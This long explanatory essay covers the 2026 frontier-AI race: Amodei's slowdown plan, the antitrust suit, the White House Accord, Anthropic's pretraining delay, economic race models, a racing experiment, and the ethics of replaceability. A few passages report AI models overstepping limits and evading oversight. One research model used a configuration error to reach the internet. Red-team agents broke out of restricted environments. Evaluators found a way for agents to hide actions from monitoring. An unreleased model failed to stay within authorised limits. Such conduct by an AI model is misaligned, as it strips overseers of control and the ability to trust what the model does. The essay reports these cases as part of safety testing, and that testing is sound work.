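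Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, who can check whether a lab follows its own safety practices. Banks sometimes have government supervisors who work this way. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

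Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which is also the easiest step, since an evaluator delays a model only if something is wrong with it. Evaluators provide verification, which may be enough in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to slow down if the others do, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing whatever the others do.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei within a day. Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

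Martin thought the labs saw themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. AI shares fell that week, giving them another reason to hesitate. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. This postpones a chance to raise a lot of money, but doesn't in itself slow research.

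### Objections from customers, Washington and Beijing

Six days after the essay, four people who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the antitrust laws don't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They cite the employees' letter as a sign that the coordination began in July.

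The plaintiffs in an antitrust lawsuit against four AI companies accept that a company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But a lab that slows down alone may lose its lead, and regulation depends on the government being willing to act.

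The evidence for the alleged agreement looks thin, because saying that an essay is right isn't obviously a deal to slow down, and Altman's firmest promise concerned evaluators. Still, there is a real danger that companies allowed to agree on a slower pace for safety could use the same agreement to spend less on improving their products. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work.

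President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him calling the prospect of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his simpler argument that "whoever wins AI wins". If only one country can win, a country that slows down on its own lets its rival win.

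Chinese state media also rejected the plan, partly because Amodei wanted to preserve America's lead. China Daily wrote that a global safety framework that excludes China "is not quite global". Both governments' objections have some merit. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the extra year he hoped for could erase that lead.

A slowdown by American labs might use up less of their lead if Chinese labs depend on American models. A lab that relies on distillation, which means training a model on the output of another developer's model, has less to copy when the leaders slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation. In late September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline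 would not limit development, but it could make a shared limit easier to negotiate.

### A second pause, a shelved model and an accord

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October.

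During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. In a separate review, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found further problems, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the repairs. The pause produced concrete improvements, but OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough.

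On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving it probably cost more than a short pause in training, because the model was weeks away from earning money and the delay was open-ended. OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Terra, its cheaper model for office chores, in October. Business customers would have noticed an agent that exceeded its instructions, so market incentives seem to explain at least part of OpenAI's caution with Astra.

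The next day Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

These measures place little burden on the companies and concern oversight more than speed. They don't change the reward for going fast, so any effect on the race must come from what the auditors reveal. One model from later in the year tries to estimate that effect. Trump signed the accord while still promising never to "stifle" AI, so the government had accepted some oversight but not a slowdown.

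### New models and a stock market listing

Companies kept releasing new models in the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released two, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

Ten days later Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

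The company's voting rules give that promise some support. The seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so outside shareholders can't force a faster pace by voting. A buyer also can't take over the company against the founders' wishes. In the kind of competition Alchian describes, a firm might lose its principles through such a takeover.

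The rules don't stop shareholders from selling, however, and many of Anthropic's shareholders are employees. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day. OpenAI's employees also had shares in 2023, when they helped defeat a board that had the legal right to act.

### Six weeks without an accident

On 30 November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and that the company had delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), no safety incident had caused the delay, and Anthropic would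 extend it if security hadn't improved enough by January.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more. The company also held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

A rough upper limit on the cost of the six-week delay to Anthropic is $2.8 billion in sales a quarter, or about 16% of sales at the third-quarter level. This assumes that sales keep growing by 47% a quarter and that all of that growth depends on new models arriving on time. The true cost is probably much smaller, because existing models still win customers and Anthropic continued smaller research projects. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

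Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day when pretraining starts. Embedded evaluators might see it, which is a good argument for having them. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, listing it among the risks to investors in its filing for the share sale. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, and so believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

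Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning despite the delay, though index funds had to buy them that day. Shares of companies including Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell because Amodei had mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own to improve security.

This is better evidence of unilateral restraint than the summer pauses, because Anthropic had no accident to repair and no rival had promised to do the same. It also goes further than Zvi expected, since he had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only with the whole industry. But six weeks is far short of the year that would be serious evidence against the power of incentives.

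### A speed limit in law

Amodei also wants Congress to pass a frontier AI law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the authorities block the training or release of models that are too dangerous. Another proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is already testing a 14-day version, with an exception for safety and security research.

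Suppose a lab takes 100 days to build a new model, then 50 days for the next one because the new model helps, then 25, and so on. Without a waiting period, it would build ten models in less than 200 days. With a 75-day wait, it could build at most about five a year, however good its models became, while a 14-day wait would allow about 26. The wait has little effect while people do most of the research, since they can keep working with older models, but it slows a lab considerably once each new model does most of the work on its successor.

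If the wait did delay each generation by 75 days, four generations would use up a nine-month lead over Chinese labs that didn't wait. This is why the third step of Amodei's plan matters to the second, even though he says the steps needn't come in order.

Smaller companies worry about being shut out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the version of this objection that critics favour, which is that rules for labs with many lawyers let the incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complained that Amodei had no plan for controlling the regulators. The proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they probably wouldn't apply to Argil, but they would apply to a start-up trying to reach the frontier. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.07% of Anthropic's annual sales at the third-quarter rate, but a quarter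 of the sales of a challenger that sells $200 million a year.

By contrast, the waiting period mostly delays whoever is ahead. Amodei also wants states to still be free to pass stricter laws and companies to still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits probably wouldn't ask for either.

Until there is a law, Amodei is relying on what he calls a "race to the top", in which competition spreads good practices as well as bad ones. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice, and he compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic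 has to race toward more powerful AI to lead the race to the top. He thinks doing both isn't worthwhile if Anthropic's best practices still aren't good enough.

The responses to Amodei's two essays suggest that practices that demand little of a company spread more easily than those that demand a lot. OpenAI matched the promise of embedded evaluators within a day. A few hours after Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become.

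## What the models and experiments of 2026 found

Researchers have modelled the AI race, and paid people to play it as a game, to try to find out how much of the labs' speed comes from competition. The pauses and delays of 2026 can't show this, because nobody can observe the same labs both with and without rivals.

Gan's model gives the most detailed numbers. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

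### From computing power to catastrophe

A lab that spends half its computing power on research finishes in 18 months, and one that spends a quarter finishes in 22. The delay is only four months because cutting research computing power to a quarter only halves the speed of research, and because each lab's total computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does.

A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer at that level, with a model that might go wrong at any time. In the main scenario, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra time at risk, so delay lowers the risk overall.

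A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the value of all of them. When the labs move at the same speed, each contributes a third of the danger. If they avoid a catastrophe, each has a business worth, say, $1 trillion, and one also wins a $3 trillion prize for commercial leadership. A lab that finishes a year before its two rivals, which finish together, has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three finish at the same time.

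Suppose the three labs are tied and one considers finishing a month later. The delay would lower its expected value by 0.25% because the money comes later, and by another 2.5% because the lab is less likely to win the prize. If all three labs waited a month, they might all be 6% more likely to survive, but one lab's delay provides only a third of that, or 2%. The lab would lose 2.75% to gain 2%, so it doesn't wait. If a rule made all three wait, their chances of winning wouldn't change, and each would lose 0.25% to gain 6%.

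The main scenario gives these results:

| What the labs face | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A prize, but each lab counts all the danger it adds for the industry | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is the single research share that maximises the labs' joint value. That value excludes harm to everyone else and benefits to customers, so the rule may not be the best one for the public. The rule is also extremely strict. If a rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the labs would do best to spend 7.7% on research, and the risk would be 47%.

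### How much of the risk comes from the prize

Removing the prize lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the 69-point gap between the race and the common rule. If the labs first had to count all the danger they add, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the prize would then close the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize closes 65% of the gap.

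The order of removal matters because the prize and the hazard externality reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates needs only a modest reward to hurry, but it has little reason to hurry if speed brings no reward. Removing either the prize or the externality therefore eliminates most of the risk, so the one removed first appears to account for most of the reduction.

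These percentages also depend on inputs that Gan assumed. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the estimate that stricter safety rules would cut the risk to 40% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats that cut as the effect of a year's pause for safety research. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and then made the prize depend on speed just strongly enough for labs in the model to do so.

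The model therefore can't show that the prize drives real labs, because it counts any other reason for haste as part of the prize. For instance, the labs' payoffs leave out what customers pay during the takeoff period, and real labs may believe that the danger is smaller than 75%.

With a starting risk of 25%, the prize explains 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, for an average of 44%, so the hazard externality explains more than the prize. Below a starting risk of about 11.8%, the fit fails because labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites found median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys asked a broader question, but if lab leaders held such views, no prize would be needed to explain their speed.

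The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, if a year's pause would still leave a risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from using powerful models rather than training new ones. In these cases slowing down does less good, and no prize makes 50% a stable choice. Labs still race, though. If the takeoff period lasts nine or twelve months and the prize depends on speed as strongly as before, they spend everything they can on research.

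### One lab's restraint, full openness and the Accord

If one lab cut its research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction if all three labs made the same cut. If the lab cut its research only to 10%, the risk would fall to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did so.

Most of the benefit comes from the lab's own restraint. If its rivals didn't react, the risk would be about 61%, so their slowing down accounts for only four points of the reduction. Gan correctly concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but if the risk really were 75%, a company that could lower it by 18 points on its own would still be doing a great deal of good.

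The size of that benefit depends on each lab adding a separate danger. If the danger came only from the leading lab, a lab in second place could stop completely without making anyone safer.

Full openness removes the race. If all three labs published their findings about capability immediately, they would work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, and the lab would share fully in both the earlier arrival and the added danger. It would then weigh the two as a common rule does, and the labs would slow to the pace that rule would set.

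Real openness would fall short of this. If labs published their findings six months late, a lab could gain a six-month lead, which would multiply its odds against each rival by about 1.6. Labs might also keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever the labs published. The model only covers catastrophes caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals, so it leaves out people who would use published methods to do harm. It also assumes that labs have the same computing power whether or not they can get ahead, although investors might not pay for research that every competitor receives free.

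The White House Accord leaves the reward for speed unchanged, so it follows directly from the model's assumptions that the labs race as before. The Accord's audits might still lower the risk by getting labs to do more safety research. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall to 54%, slightly lower than if one lab almost stopped its research. Labs would also raise their research share to 75%, leaving no computing power for customers. Real labs could hardly do that, but the model allows it because it ignores customers' payments. With a common rule and the same safety spending, the risk would be 4%.

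The model has no way to represent what auditors might reveal, and the Accord doesn't require companies to publish it.

### When firms can react to each other

Labs in that model choose a speed once and keep to it, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety improves at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits. The race has no finish line, and each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's grows.

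Suppose a firm's profits rise by 20% a year from its own progress at full speed and fall by 10% a year from its rival's, while safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms advance only as fast as safety does, they run no risk. If both race at full speed, their profits grow about 5 percentage points faster each year. They therefore prefer to race when the risk of disaster from racing is below 5% a year, even if they could agree not to.

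A leader that slows down alone gives up about 10 percentage points of growth a year. If the danger is above about 10%, the leader slows down for a while even if its rival never does, so a permanent race is not an equilibrium. If the danger is between 5% and 10%, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do, much as in the stag hunt.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can keep their models secret for a while, because a firm can speed up unnoticed and keep the lead it builds. In the same example, with a 6% risk and a discount rate of 15% a year, the firms can sustain restraint only if models stay hidden for no more than about two years. With a 5.2% risk, the limit is about five months. Above 10%, they can sustain restraint however long models stay hidden. So in this example, a few months of secrecy matter only when the risk is barely large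 enough to make restraint worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking unreleased models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, seeing rivals' capabilities sometimes raised the danger, but teams chose their safety level only once and couldn't respond to what a rival did next.

### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

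Suppose the firm that succeeds has a 50% chance of gaining 6 and a 50% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 10. Success is worth −2 to that firm on average. A firm that drops out and lets a rival succeed still faces the 50% chance of disaster, so it gets −5 on average. It does better to stay in and try to win, although every firm would prefer that nobody succeeded. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, this helps explain why AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development.

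More resources for each firm always bring the technology sooner. They also raise the risk when the number of firms is above the critical number, but can lower it when the number is below, because firms spend some of the resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a handful of labs, but nobody knows whether frontier AI is above or below the critical number.

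### Where the models disagree

The three models differ on whether great danger can stop a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because a disaster would end a firm's growing profits and the firm can slow down as soon as the danger gets too high. In Gan's model, three labs race with a 75% risk, because each ignores most of the danger it adds and wants a large prize. In the third, firms race because dropping out wouldn't protect them from a rival's disaster. The answer for real labs depends on how quickly they can respond to one another and on whether being first brings a lasting advantage.

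The models also differ on what happens when one firm holds back. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm commits convincingly to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model of three labs, when one lab cuts back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is less. In the main scenario, the prize is exactly three times that amount, so rivals don't react to a small cut and slow down only for a large one. Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader's restraint can lead to lasting safety if its rival is willing to join in, but only gives away the lead if the rival is determined to race.

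In both models that vary the number of labs, having more labs raises the risk. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan calculated these figures by assuming that, for any given research share, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab added its own danger instead, each lab might do less research, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated. Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms.

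### A race between paid players

An experiment can test whether people react to a rival's last move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them, with each player representing a company. In all, 340 people completed the experiment.

In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's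 moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a game of nine rounds, two players who are always safe earn 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe earn 61 on average if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 7 if it is 90%. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a player who makes a single unsafe move against an opponent who is always safe wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback.

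Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from picking a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected people's general taste for gambling to predict their choices. Neither was true. After the first round, players were unsafe on 56% of moves in both groups. They added the 10% group later, and its players were unsafe on 64% of moves.

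Players also tended to copy their rivals. In one of the main statistical models, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe move was 0.640 on the log-odds scale, so an unsafe move by the rival multiplied a player's odds of being unsafe by e^0.640, or about 1.9. A player with a 50% chance of being unsafe after a rival's safe move would have a 65% chance after an unsafe one. This estimate applies to players who had just been safe and had an average lead or deficit.

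The effect was weaker in the type of model the researchers had planned to use, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, the rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 1.3, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each further step behind multiplied a player's odds of being unsafe by about 1.3, after adjusting for first-round choices. Without that adjustment, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimate was reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again. All these findings come from analysis the researchers hadn't planned, and they don't show that one move caused the next.

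### How far the players resemble labs

A lab's leaders have months to decide, lawyers and investors to answer to, and far more than £2 at stake. In the game, a setback hurt only the winner, so players never had to consider harm to anyone else. They could also see each other's moves immediately, whereas labs can hide a training run.

Every group had a rival and a prize, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. An unsafe move also earned more in every round, whatever the other player did, and some people may have chosen it for that reason alone.

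Still, labs have copied one another in similar ways. Google hurried out a chatbot after OpenAI did, and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators within a day of Anthropic doing the same. The experiment makes it a little more plausible that people commonly respond to rivals this way, and that the copying isn't peculiar to a few executives. If so, Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms react to each other, may be more realistic than models in which labs set their speed once. But copying can spread recklessness as easily as restraint, and players in the experiment acted unsafely more than half the time.

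### What experts believe

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The experts rated 24 AI risks by how much harm each might do within five years. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5. Only AI with dangerous capabilities scored as high.

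On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments continued as they were. Saeri and colleagues call this figure a summary of belief, not a real-world frequency. Their broad definition of catastrophe includes more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, which is about as much market value as Google's parent lost in a day over a chatbot advertisement. Competition would do harm mostly by making other dangers on the list, such as cyberattacks, more likely, so the percentages for different risks can't be added together.

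The experts also estimated the risks if companies and governments took practical precautions. They still gave five risks, including dangerous capabilities and extreme concentration of power, more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to between 5% and 10%, so they apparently thought precautions could substantially reduce the danger from a race.

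## What one researcher's choice can change, 1944 to 2026

Race models treat each lab as a single decision-maker, but a lab depends on people who can refuse to work for it. A common reason not to refuse is that someone else would do the same work. Replaceability is how far that is true, and it varies widely between jobs.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay about leaving, he recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and Rotblat asked to return to Britain. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds at that point.

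Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he later asked why they stayed. Some were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Nielsen writes that Rotblat knew his departure wouldn't change whether the Allies built or used the bomb. It couldn't influence his colleagues either, because he had to keep his reasons to himself. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Rotblat showed the accusation was false, but he still had to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

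Afterwards Rotblat moved into medical physics, organised a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy, and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, and Nielsen credits the conferences with helping to make nuclear treaties possible. If so, Rotblat achieved far more through this later work than by leaving the Manhattan Project. But some of his former colleagues who had stayed on the project to the end also attended Pugwash, so he didn't need to leave early to do that work. The physicist John Wheeler, whose brother died fighting in Italy in 1944, regretted only that the bomb had not come sooner.

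### The chemist and the bandits

In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams invented a harder case, retold in God and the Good Life's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*. George, a chemist with poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

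A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, would apparently have to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams had two objections, according to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021). One is that this reasoning makes George responsible for what other people do. The other, which Williams thought more important, is that nobody can keep their integrity while reasoning this way, because they must be ready to drop their deepest commitments whenever somebody else would behave worse. Both are reasons for George to refuse even if refusing changes nothing, so they don't help estimate how much a refusal changes.

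Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, took up that question in a 1975 essay, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He distinguished the excuse that one person's act makes very little difference from the excuse that it makes none.

His example of the first involves 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits return, but now they have moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has done noticeable harm to anyone.

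If each unnoticeable theft counts as zero harm, the whole raid does no harm, which is absurd. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. He called this the principle of divisibility. Across 100 villagers, each bandit's share adds up to one whole lunch, the same as in the first raid.

But the bean example doesn't settle George's case, because a bandit who stays at home leaves one more bean on every plate only if no reserve bandit takes his place. Glover therefore looked for side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down weapons work might do something more useful instead, and the refusal might make such work less respectable among colleagues. Glover was also sceptical of taking the job in order to work slowly, because people who practise deceit at work may find it hard not to deceive elsewhere. But he conceded that side effects don't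 always decide the matter, for instance when the scientist is little known, has a large family and has few other prospects, as is more or less true of George.

Some harms happen all at once when enough people take part. Kagan (2011) describes the problem this creates for people who judge acts by their results, since no single person seems to make a difference. Suppose a lab cancels one project for every ten researchers it loses. Nine of every ten departures then change nothing, and the tenth leads the lab to cancel a project. A researcher who doesn't know how many others are leaving has a one in ten chance of being the tenth, so each departure cancels a tenth of a project on average.

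### How much of a worker the market replaces

Economists can estimate how often someone else would take a job that one person turns down. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014), in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, points out that joining an industry can change the number of jobs in it, by an amount that depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to pay.

Let d be the elasticity of demand, meaning that employers want d% fewer workers when pay rises by 1%. Let s be the elasticity of supply, meaning that s% more people want the work when pay rises by 1%. Suppose an industry has N workers of equal ability and one of them leaves for good. Employers compete for the rest, so pay rises by some small fraction x. Employers then give up d × x × N posts, and s × x × N new people come in. Between them, the abandoned posts and the newcomers must account for the one person who left:

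d × x × N + s × x × N = 1

So x × N equals 1/(d + s), and the number of posts that disappear is

fall in total work = d / (d + s)

Suppose 1,000 researchers each earn $1 million a year. If d is 1 and s is 0.5, one departure raises pay by about $667, and total work falls by two-thirds of a worker because newcomers replace the other third. If s is 4, because many qualified people are waiting for a slightly better offer, pay rises by only $200 and total work falls by one-fifth of a worker. These fractions are averages over many departures. By the same reasoning, someone who joins the industry adds two-thirds of a worker in the first case and one-fifth in the second.

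"Someone else will do it" is therefore strictly true only if employers will fill a fixed number of posts whatever the wage, so that d is zero, or if the supply of equally good people is unlimited. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours helped to popularise the idea of replaceability but later warned against overusing it. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* objects to people who take a harmful job and dismiss the harm because somebody else would have done it. Replaceability shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller.

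The formula assumes that newcomers are as good as the person who left. Suppose instead that each does a fraction r of that person's work, and that a lab can't make up the difference by hiring more of them. The loss is then

1 − r × s / (d + s)

If d is 1, s is 4 and newcomers are half as productive, the loss is 0.6 of a worker instead of 0.2. In George's story, d is zero and his zealous rival might have an r of 1.5, so his refusal would add half a worker's worth of weapons research. Few jobs in AI resemble Williams's extreme case.

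Evidence on the scarcity of frontier researchers is mixed. Google's offer of $6 million a year to Ilya Sutskever in 2015 suggests the very best are hard to find. But Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had studied mathematics and worked in commodities before OpenAI hired him in 2023, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. If labs can turn traders into researchers, the supply is fairly elastic. We can't infer s from high pay alone, because s depends on how many more people would come if pay rose further. s is probably low for the few who lead research and higher for everyone else. It must also be higher over five years than over five months, since new people need training.

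An AI lab can replace someone quickly by hiring from a rival, but the rival then has a vacancy, so the figures must cover the whole industry. As AI does more of the work of building AI, a lab may also replace a departing researcher with computing power. In that case d is high, and the formula gives a large fall in human work even though the research hardly slows.

Even a real effect looks tiny beside the whole industry. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, losing the equivalent of two-thirds of one researcher out of 1,000 delays the industry by about six hours a year. Glover warned that the size of a problem can make a worthwhile contribution to it look trivial. Suppose again that a year's delay leads to 10 million deaths, but also lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives on average. Those six hours would then save about 47,000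 lives on balance. If delay doesn't make AI safer, they would lead to about 6,700 deaths, so a researcher's estimate of how much delay improves safety matters more than the exact values of d and s.

### Choosing what to work on

Safety researchers may also be replaceable, because a lab might have paid someone else to do the same work. This is most likely for safety work that helps a company sell its products. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned racial slurs from Twitter users. Nielsen thinks this failure helped give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to develop ways to make chatbots behave. He also points to airlines, where deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. Passengers notice crashes immediately, and airlines lose money from them. Markets supply too little safety when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other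 people, as with polluted rivers.

Nielsen argued in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that market-supplied safety can even add to the danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Alignment research makes AI systems acceptable to customers, governments and the press, which attracts money and speeds up development. Yet in his view the main danger is the power such systems would create, such as the ability to design a deadly virus, whether a person or an AI used that power. A system that refuses dangerous requests offers little protection if others can build one that doesn't. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be much more helpful with pandemic viruses.

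Nielsen compares aligning a model to making matches safe. People control fire mainly by changing what surrounds the match, through building materials, alarms and fire brigades, and the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on this by 2014. He believes many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hopes he is wrong.

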